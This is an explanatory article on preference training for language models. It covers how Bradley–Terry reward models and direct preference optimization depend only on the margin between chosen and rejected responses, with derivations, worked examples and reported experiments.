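# Preference training that depends only on the margin between chosen and rejected responses

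## Training a language model on pairs of responses

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, and trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. Since 2023 many developers have used a shorter method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The two methods work quite differently, but both start from a loss, the number that training reduces, which depends only on how far the better response is ahead of the worse one.

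### The model as a probability distribution

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

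$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is a response of T tokens. The policy π is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over all the responses it could give to a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. In preference training, the action is usually the whole response.

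A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18, their product. Longer responses have tiny probabilities. For example, a response of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. People therefore work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the response's probability, which turns the product into a sum. The short response has a log-probability of about −1.7 and the long one about −44.6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a fall of 1 makes the response about 2.7 times less likely.

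The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one. Suppose that a policy has only three possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that training cuts the second from 0.3 to 0.1. The missing 0.2 could go to either of the other two responses or be split between them. A real model has a vast number of possible responses, and no one has read nearly all of them, so probability taken from one response can go to others that no one has examined.

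### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before either kind of preference training. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not necessarily answer it. Given a prompt asking for the capital of France, for example, it may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). SFT trains the model to imitate good answers to prompts by raising the probability of each token in those answers.

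*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that OpenAI used a screening test to select 40 contractors and hired them to write demonstrations of the behaviour it wanted. The resulting supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset had about 13,000 prompts.

The SFT loss depends only on the probability of the given response, and it falls as that probability rises. Preference losses have no such absolute target. After SFT, developers usually sample the responses for comparison from the resulting model and keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model, against which they measure later changes.

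### Why people compare instead of scoring

Good demonstrations are slow to write, but a person who could not write the best answer can often recognise it. Lambert gives this as the basic reason for preference training in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also say in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

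Comparing two responses is more reliable than scoring each one because labellers use scales differently. One labeller's 4 out of 5 is another's 3, and the same labeller may grow stricter over an afternoon. A comparison needs no shared scale, because the same person judges both responses at the same time. Comparisons also suit questions that have no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. Lambert reports that, in practice, teams train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Even a team that starts from ratings may turn them into comparisons, for instance by pairing the highest-rated of several responses to a prompt with a lower-rated one picked at random.

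Language models increasingly judge the pairs, since they are much cheaper than people. Rafailov and colleagues compared the judgments of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of human volunteers on pairs of summaries. When both summaries came from well-performing systems, two people agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with people on 67%. When one summary came from a much weaker system, the figures were 87% and 85%. By this measure, GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person. But two people disagreed on about one in three close calls, so a single label on such a pair is weak evidence of which response is better. When given a simple question, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers had to ask explicitly about concision. These results are from 2023, and later models are far more capable. Lambert wrote in 2026 that AI-made preference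 data performs comparably to human data in academic work, while the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

### One pair, from prompt to label

In his lecture, Lambert uses two answers to a prompt that asks for the capital of France. Answer A is the single word "Paris." Answer B adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is the home of the Eiffel Tower. Developers typically get two such answers by running the SFT model twice on the same prompt. A labeller then sees them side by side, with written instructions on what counts as better, and marks a preference. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale that ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with no option for a tie.

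Suppose the labeller marks 6, a mild preference for B. The team keeps only which response was preferred and stores a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response (B) and the rejected response (A). A mark of 8 would have produced the same record, so the pair doesn't record how strong the preference was. It also doesn't record that both answers are correct. If the two answers had been "Lyon" and "Marseille, I think", the labeller would still have had to pick one, and it would have entered the data as the chosen response. "Chosen" means better than the other response shown, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any wider sense. He adds that models can still learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong, provided the labels are good.

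Developers can also get pairs more quickly. The InstructGPT labellers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a ranking of four responses contains six pairs. Some pairs need no judge. For the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase", a developer can run a model once with the second sentence and once without it, use a program to check which output is all lowercase, and store that one as chosen.

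### Two routes from pairs to a trained policy

The older method uses preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by adding a small final layer that outputs one number. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on labellers' rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Because the reward model can score responses that no person has seen, they could then train the policy on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. They sampled responses from the policy, scored each one with the reward model, and adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how far a single update can move the policy.

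Developers normally penalize the policy for drifting away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this: the reward model is accurate only for the sort of responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI used this procedure to train InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3's.

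DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. A response's score is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, which measures how much more probable training has made it. Rafailov and colleagues derived the method from the same objective as RLHF, reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In their test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human volunteers who compared DPO and PPO summaries directly chose DPO in 58% of cases. The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters, but developers have since used DPO or variants of it on much larger ones, including Meta's Llama 3 Instruct. Lambert concludes that the choice among the many variants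 matters far less than the starting model and the data.

In reinforcement learning, developers keep drawing new responses from the policy as it changes. If a strange response becomes probable, it will eventually be sampled and scored, and a low score will make it less probable. Ordinary DPO uses pairs that are fixed before training starts, so a response that is in none of them is never scored, however probable it becomes. Lambert mentions DPO's reliance on responses from earlier or other models as one proposed reason why methods that generate new responses during training may have a higher performance ceiling.

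### Reward and reinforcement

Reward is the score that training assigns to a response. Reinforcement is the change that a training update makes to the probability of that response. An update can make a high-reward response less likely or a low-reward response more likely.

Suppose a developer samples four responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them 8, 9, 9 and 10. REINFORCE Leave One Out, a common algorithm that Lambert describes, compares each score with the average of the others. The update makes a response more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. For the first response, the average of the others is about 9.3 and the difference is about −1.3, so the update lowers the probability of a response that scored 8. On another prompt, the scores might be 2, 1, 0 and 0. The first response is then about 1.7 above the average of the others, so the update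 makes it more likely even though it scored only 2.

Lambert notes that subtracting a baseline such as the average reduces the noise in the updates and leaves the expected update unchanged. Responses are compared with each other even without a baseline, because their probabilities sum to one and an update can make one response more likely only by making others less likely. Over many samples, the effect on a response therefore depends on whether it scores higher than what the policy would otherwise have produced. The reward in this setting is a number used to calculate an update, not something the model receives and likes, so one has to look at the update to know which behaviour training has strengthened.

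### A loss that depends only on the margin

The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. In the usual reward model, which is based on the Bradley–Terry model of how scores translate into preferences, the loss on a preference pair depends only on the margin. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same loss as scores of −50 and −51. The trained model's scores can therefore be used to rank responses to the same prompt, but not to tell whether any of them is good.

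In DPO the scores are changes in log-probability, so the same property affects the model's behaviour more directly. If the chosen response's log-probability rises by 1 and the rejected one's does not change, the margin is 1. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 6, the margin is also 1 and the loss is the same, even though the policy has become about 150 times less likely to give the response that the labeller preferred.

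## What a Bradley–Terry reward model learns and what it leaves open

A labeller picks one of two responses, but a reward model has to output a number for each. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and analysts have used it to rank sports teams from their match results. It assumes that every item has a score r, and that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

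$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.731 and 3 gives 0.953. Equivalently, each item has a positive strength, e raised to the power of its score, and its chance of winning is its share of the two items' combined strength. An item with strength 3 therefore beats an item with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons.

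Websites that rank chatbots by asking visitors to compare their answers use the Bradley–Terry model much as sports analysts do. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one such ranking in which 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average. That is enough data to estimate a separate score for every chatbot. In reward modelling the competitors are responses, and a typical response appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate its score separately. The reward model therefore computes the score from the text, so it can apply what it learns from one pair to responses that no one has compared.

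Sun and colleagues also state the assumptions about labellers that the model requires. Each response has a fixed true score. Each labeller adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the share of labellers who pick response A over response B is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the result is a similar model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

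Under these assumptions, the margin between two responses depends only on the share of labellers who prefer each one. If 99% of them prefer A to B, the margin is ln 99, or about 4.6, even if A is better only because B has a spelling mistake. If half of them love a florid poem and hate a plain one, and the other half feel the reverse, the margin is zero. Most people may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, so the fitted scores depend on which responses the developers chose to compare.

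### The loss and its gradient

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means that they look for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. Write m for the margin of a preference pair. The model gives the label a probability of σ(m). Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the loss for the pair:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

Lambert points out that both forms appear in the literature, and that the logarithm must be taken before averaging over pairs, because maximizing the average probability is a different objective. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that assigns the label a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 on that pair, compared with 0.69 for a model that assigns it 0.5.

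The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two scores are:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_{\text{chosen}}} = -(1 - \sigma(m)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_{\text{rejected}}} = 1 - \sigma(m)$$

For each pair, gradient descent pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal strength, 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin. That strength is the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being preferred, and it shrinks as the margin grows.

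| Chosen score | Rejected score | Margin | Preference probability | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 102 | 101 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

If four labellers compare the same two responses and three prefer A, each of the three pairs that favour A increases the margin m between A and B with a gradient of size 1 − σ(m), and the pair that favours B decreases it with a gradient of size σ(m). These gradients cancel when σ(m) is 0.75, at a margin of about 1.1, so the fitted margin reproduces the labellers' split. If all four prefer A, the gradients never cancel, and the margin keeps growing more and more slowly for as long as training continues. Lambert says that developers usually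 train a reward model on each pair only once, to avoid overfitting.

The loss's gradients with respect to the chosen and rejected scores are equal and opposite, so it has no gradient with respect to the pair's average score. The average can still drift, because training updates the model's weights rather than the scores directly, but the loss does not correct this drift. A reward model's final layer often includes a constant that it adds to every score. The chosen and rejected responses contribute equal and opposite gradients to this constant, so the preference loss never changes it.

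### Adding an offset to every score for a prompt

A prompt offset is a constant c(x) that one adds to the scores of all responses to the prompt x. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any preference pair with chosen response y₁ and rejected response y₂:

$$r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) = r(x, y_1) + c(x) - r(x, y_2) - c(x) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

The offset c cancels, so the margin stays the same, as does everything that depends only on it, including the preference probability, the loss and the gradient on each score. This holds for any value of c, which can differ between prompts, for example 100 for one and −7 for the next.

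Suppose a reward model is given a prompt asking for the capital of France, and it scores "Paris" 2 and "Paris, I think" 1. For the capital of Australia, it scores "Sydney" 102 and "Melbourne, maybe" 101. If the labellers preferred the more confident answer each time, the loss is the same for both pairs because the margin is 1 in each, even though both answers about Australia are wrong. Reading the scores as a measure of quality would make "Sydney" seem a far better answer than "Paris".

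Testing the model on new pairs doesn't reveal the problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that an offset doesn't change how the model ranks responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't change the model's accuracy on pairs either. Common benchmarks for reward models, such as RewardBench, check only whether the model ranks responses to the same prompt in the order people prefer.

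### How far comparisons determine the scores

Comparisons determine the margins between responses as well as their ranking. If 73% of labellers prefer A to B and 95% prefer A to C, the margins are about 1 and 3, so B is about 2 ahead of C. The model then predicts that 88% of labellers would prefer B to C, which a developer can check.

Sun and colleagues prove a general version, in which the reward model's scores approach the true scores, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the true score is a smooth function of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response together, and that labellers are not nearly unanimous too often. It also assumes that the network has a suitable size and mostly zero weights, and that training ends near the lowest loss the network can reach.

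When preferences are nearly unanimous, the margin becomes very sensitive to small errors in the probability. Estimating 0.505 when the true probability is 0.500 puts the margin off by 0.02, but estimating 0.995 when the true probability is 0.990 puts it off by 0.7. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses of fairly similar quality. Pairs with an obvious winner are easy to label, but their labels give little information about how far ahead the winner is.

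The theorem guarantees little at realistic sizes. Its error bound contains the factor n^(−k/(k+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding and k is a constant that is larger for smoother score functions. With k = 4 and d = 2,000, this factor falls by only about 3% as n grows from one to a million. Reward models may learn much faster than this worst case, but only experiments can show that.

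Sun and colleagues' theorem allows the two responses in a pair to answer different prompts. If enough such pairs link the prompts together, the "additive constant" is the same for the whole dataset and does no harm, because it shifts every score equally. In ordinary preference data, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so each prompt keeps its own unknown constant. Assuming a smooth score function doesn't remove these constants, because adding an offset that varies smoothly from prompt to prompt keeps the function smooth.

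Comparing responses across prompts would therefore be one way to fix the offsets. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons for a different reason, which is that two answers to the same prompt are often too similar for a label to carry much information. They trained reward models on 40,000 pairs of responses, either to the same prompt or to randomly chosen prompts, and used each model to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. The models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses, and the gain was largest when the same-prompt responses were similar in quality. However, the labeller was another reward model with simulated errors. A human labeller would have to decide, for example, whether a good sonnet is better than a decent answer about tax, and the experiment gives no evidence that people can do this consistently. Picking the best response to a single prompt also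 doesn't depend on the offsets, so the experiment doesn't measure whether cross-prompt pairs fixed them.

### When the offset matters

In reinforcement learning on a given prompt, the offset doesn't change which policy is better. An offset of 100 raises every policy's expected reward on that prompt by 100. The penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't depend on the reward, so the best trade-off between reward and penalty stays the same. REINFORCE Leave One Out also removes the offset from each update, because the average it subtracts includes the offset.

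The offset does matter when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps those with the highest scores, for instance to select training data. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 3 and 1, and those to another score 2 and 0. Keeping the top two of the four selects the better response to each prompt. Adding an offset of 5 to the second prompt's scores raises them to 7 and 5, so the same rule keeps both of its responses and none from the first prompt.

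A fixed cut-off has the same weakness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off for each of six publicly available reward models so that it kept 30% of the responses to half of the prompts in HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses. On the other half, the same cut-offs kept 26% to 35%. On a related dataset, HelpSteer2, the cut-offs for five of the six models kept 46% to 60%.

### What ratings pin down

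Developers can also train a reward model by regression on ratings, which penalizes the squared difference between each response's score and the rating that a person gave it. For n responses to one prompt, with scores r, ratings h and errors e = r − h, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split this loss into two terms (a bar marks the average over the responses):

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

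An offset adds the same amount to every error, so it leaves the first term unchanged. The second term grows as an offset moves the average score away from the average rating. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2, scores of 4 and 2 give a loss of zero. Scores of 104 and 102 have the right difference, so the first term is still zero, but the second term is 100 squared, or 10,000. A Bradley–Terry loss would be the same for both sets of scores.

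Regression therefore fixes a zero point for every prompt. If the best of four responses gets a score near 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, the developer has reason to think that all four are poor. But differences between labellers' scales, which comparisons avoid, matter again. If a strict labeller rates all the responses to a prompt, regression attributes the low average to the responses rather than to the labeller.

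Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much the second term matters for selecting data. They used HelpSteer, in which one person rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4, and trained small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. One version used the full regression loss. Another shuffled the average ratings among prompts, so that the second term pulled each prompt's average score towards the wrong value. A third dropped the second term, so its loss, like a Bradley–Terry loss, was insensitive to offsets. Each version scored all the responses to 1,123 new prompts, and the researchers kept the top 30% and looked up the human ratings of those responses. The results for the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, were as follows.

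| Training target | Same-prompt pairs ranked correctly | Average rating of the responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt averages | 0.753 | 3.35 |
| Shuffled prompt averages | 0.747 | 3.23 |
| No prompt averages | 0.761 | 3.23 |

The model trained without prompt averages was the best at ranking responses to the same prompt, but the set it selected had an average rating 0.118 points below that of the model trained with correct averages (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). Choosing between these reward models by their accuracy on pairs would therefore have favored the worse one for this task. Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.85, and a selector that knew all the ratings would have reached 3.81, so the model with correct averages achieved about 52% of the possible improvement over random selection and the one without them about 39%. Training with correct averages also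 gave better selections in all five training runs and for a model about a third of the size.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, this time including a Bradley–Terry version. On 378 other HelpSteer prompts, the responses selected by the regression model had an average rating of 3.22, and those selected by the Bradley–Terry model averaged 3.04, a difference of 0.180 points (interval 0.124 to 0.244). The two models ranked responses to the same prompt about equally well, with accuracies of 0.681 and 0.668.

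The missing prompt averages account for only part of this deficit. A regression model trained on the same pairs without prompt averages reached 3.16, so the averages contributed about 0.06 points. The remaining 0.12 must come from other differences between the two kinds of training. One difference is that the regression models learned from graded ratings, while the Bradley–Terry model learned only from which response was preferred.

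### Removing the offset afterwards

A developer who already has a Bradley–Terry reward model might estimate the offset for each prompt and subtract it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. For each prompt, they generated 12 extra responses, averaged their scores and subtracted the average from the candidate responses' scores. This doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked.

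It made the selection worse for all six models. The average rating of the kept responses fell from 3.20–3.33 to 2.94–3.25, and random selection would have given 2.83. The three models trained on pairs lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points, and the three trained on ratings lost between 0.07 and 0.15. On a set of prompts with checkable instructions, the share of kept responses that followed the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. The effect was smaller on news summaries, and one model's result barely changed.

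So the raw scores of models trained on pairs carried useful information about which prompts had better responses, even though their loss doesn't train for it. One likely reason is that a single network scores all the responses. If it learns from some prompts that vague answers lose to specific ones, it may give vague answers low scores on other prompts too, so a prompt with only vague answers would get a low average score.

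The subtraction also did harm because it removed that information. A prompt's average score may be high because of an arbitrary offset, or because the prompt is easy and most answers to it are good. Both causes affect the scores of the extra responses, so subtracting their average removes the real difference along with the arbitrary one. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the scores, such as ratings.

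The raw scores are still far from a common scale across prompts. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores, while the human ratings hardly varied from prompt to prompt. The models trained on ratings also showed this pattern, so regression doesn't guarantee accurate prompt averages on new data.

It is also unclear how much a better selection helps the model trained on it. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected training data once with raw scores and once with the adjusted ones, then trained a policy on each set with DPO. Less than a third of the combined data appeared in both sets, yet judges found no difference between the resulting policies. The policies had hardly improved on their starting model, and the AI judges often changed their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers,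 so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

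## How direct preference optimization trains on the margin

DPO uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the RLHF objective, and their derivation also shows which parts of that objective the loss no longer enforces.

### The best policy for a given reward

For one prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

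The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the policy differs from the reference model π_ref. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Each unit of KL divergence lowers the objective as much as losing β units of reward.

Since r equals β ln e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the whole objective becomes

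$$-\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

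The objective then equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. The best policy therefore gives each response its reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose only three responses are possible, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The best policy then depends on β.

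| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

### From the best policy to a loss on pairs

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different responses of 200 tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. RLHF gets around this by sampling responses and moving the policy towards π\* with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

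$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it is a prompt offset, and a Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the offset cancels:

$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \beta \left[\ln \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right] = \beta m$$

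The bracket is the margin m, measured in log-probability relative to the reference model. Putting βm into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of the unknown π\*, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma(\beta m) = \ln(1 + e^{-\beta m})$$

Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference model. No sampling is necessary, and Z(x) has disappeared.

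The loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down with equal strength, just as a reward model's loss pushes its two scores. The strength is β(1 − σ(βm)), so pairs the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make a language model degenerate.

DPO also sets the offset, though only by convention. Because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, DPO represents the reward function for which Z(x) is 1, out of all those that differ only by an offset. In the three-response example at β = 1, ln Z is 1.03, so the implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 instead of 0, 1 and 2. Adding 100 to all three original rewards would not change the implicit rewards. A positive implicit reward means that a response is better than a kind of average over the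 reference model's responses, which may themselves be poor.

The choice of reference model matters for the same reason. When possible, Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model that generated the responses as the reference. For Anthropic's public dialogue dataset, whose responses came from an unknown model, they trained a model to imitate the chosen responses and used that instead.

### What β does

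In the DPO loss, β only multiplies the margin m, and there is no separate penalty for drift from the reference model. β sets how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. Suppose 75% of labellers prefer one response to another. The loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.75, so βm = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At β = 1, the margin is 1.10, and the odds of the preferred response against the other are three times what they were under the reference model. At β = 5, the odds rise by only 25%. At β = 0.1, the margin is 11, and the odds rise by a factor of 59,000.

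Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in an experiment on writing positive film reviews. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range on summarization, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge the summaries. At β = 0.01, DPO moved the policy far from the reference model and the summaries got worse. At β = 100, the policy stayed too close to the reference model to reach its best performance. Within a wide range of settings, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

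### A family of losses on the margin

Tang and colleagues treat preference training as a classification problem in which the model predicts which response in each pair the labeller picked. The number of wrong predictions is constant until a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero between flips and gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Statisticians have long used smoother functions instead, which fall as the model becomes more confident in the correct prediction. Any such function f gives a preference loss f(βm), provided that it slopes downwards at a margin of zero. DPO uses the function from logistic regression.

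Two other published methods also train on the margin. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge function from support vector machines, and identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared error.

| Method | Loss on a pair | Where the push stops | At large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ln(1 + e^(−βm)) | Nowhere | The margin keeps growing, with a push that fades roughly as e^(−βm) |
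| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βm) | At m = 1/β | No push in either direction |
| IPO | (βm − 1)² | At m = 1/β | The push reverses and narrows the margin, more strongly the further it has overshot |

The table uses Tang and colleagues' scaling. Other papers use a different target for IPO. *BPO* (2024), for example, gives it as 1/(2β), which only changes what a given value of β means.

The SLiC entry also simplifies the original method. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied the hinge to the raw log-probabilities, without subtracting the reference model's, and added a term that keeps the model close to given target texts. The hinge in that version gives no gradient on a pair if the chosen response is already far enough ahead before training starts.

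Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, describe an even more general family of losses. Each loss is a convex function of ln π(y⁺) − ln π(y⁻), and the function can differ from pair to pair. It can include the reference model's two log-probabilities because they are constant for each pair. Razin and colleagues point out that reducing such a loss only requires the gap between ln π(y⁺) and ln π(y⁻) to grow.

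The choice of function seems to matter less than the choice of β. Tang and colleagues found that the variants reached similar peak quality at a similar distance from the reference model, but the β needed was about 1 for the squared error and about 10 for most of the others. When they instead used Google's PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries, every variant did best with β between 0.1 and 1. The best β depended on the test as well as the loss, so a value chosen for one method needs to be checked before it is used with another.

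### Why DPO has no finite target margin

In most preference data, each pair has a single label. The DPO loss on such a pair falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so no finite margin is best. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the drift penalty can't prevent this when labellers always prefer y to y′. The Bradley–Terry model can reproduce those choices only with an infinite difference in reward, so the best policy gives y′ a probability of zero, however large the penalty's weight β is.

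The labels on a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree about which response is better. If 80% of all labellers would prefer one of the responses, three labels on that pair will all agree 52% of the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this because it has a separate reward model, which DPO lacks, and developers deliberately underfit that model, which keeps its scores finite.

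Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds of winning a comparison, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. RLHF and DPO maximize this quantity when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO instead maximizes p itself. Because p lies between 0 and 1, its values for two responses can't differ by more than 1, so the best margin under IPO's objective is finite, at most 2/β in Tang and colleagues' scaling.

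The three losses also respond differently when many people label the same pair and disagree. Minimizing the average loss over their labels gives these margins at β = 1:

| Share preferring the chosen response | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 100% | No finite margin | 1 or more | 1 |

DPO and IPO both learn a wider margin as agreement on the preferred response grows, whereas SLiC learns the same margin for a narrow majority as for a large one.

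Margins stay finite in practice even though the target is infinite, because the push fades quickly as the margin grows. If the margin grew at a speed equal to the push, with β = 1, it would take about 152 units of time to go from 0 to 5 and about 21,900 more to go from 5 to 10. The final margin therefore depends on when the developer stops training. Tang and colleagues add that people are almost never unanimous in practice, and that losses like DPO's behave reasonably well when people disagree.

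### Two policies with the same loss

IPO's finite target limits the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, but not the probability of either. Suppose that β is 1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10. Policies A and B are two possible results of training.

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
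| Rejected response | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| All other responses | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.958 |
| Score of the chosen response | 0 | 0.693 | −1.609 |
| Score of the rejected response | 0 | −1.609 | −3.912 |
| Margin | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

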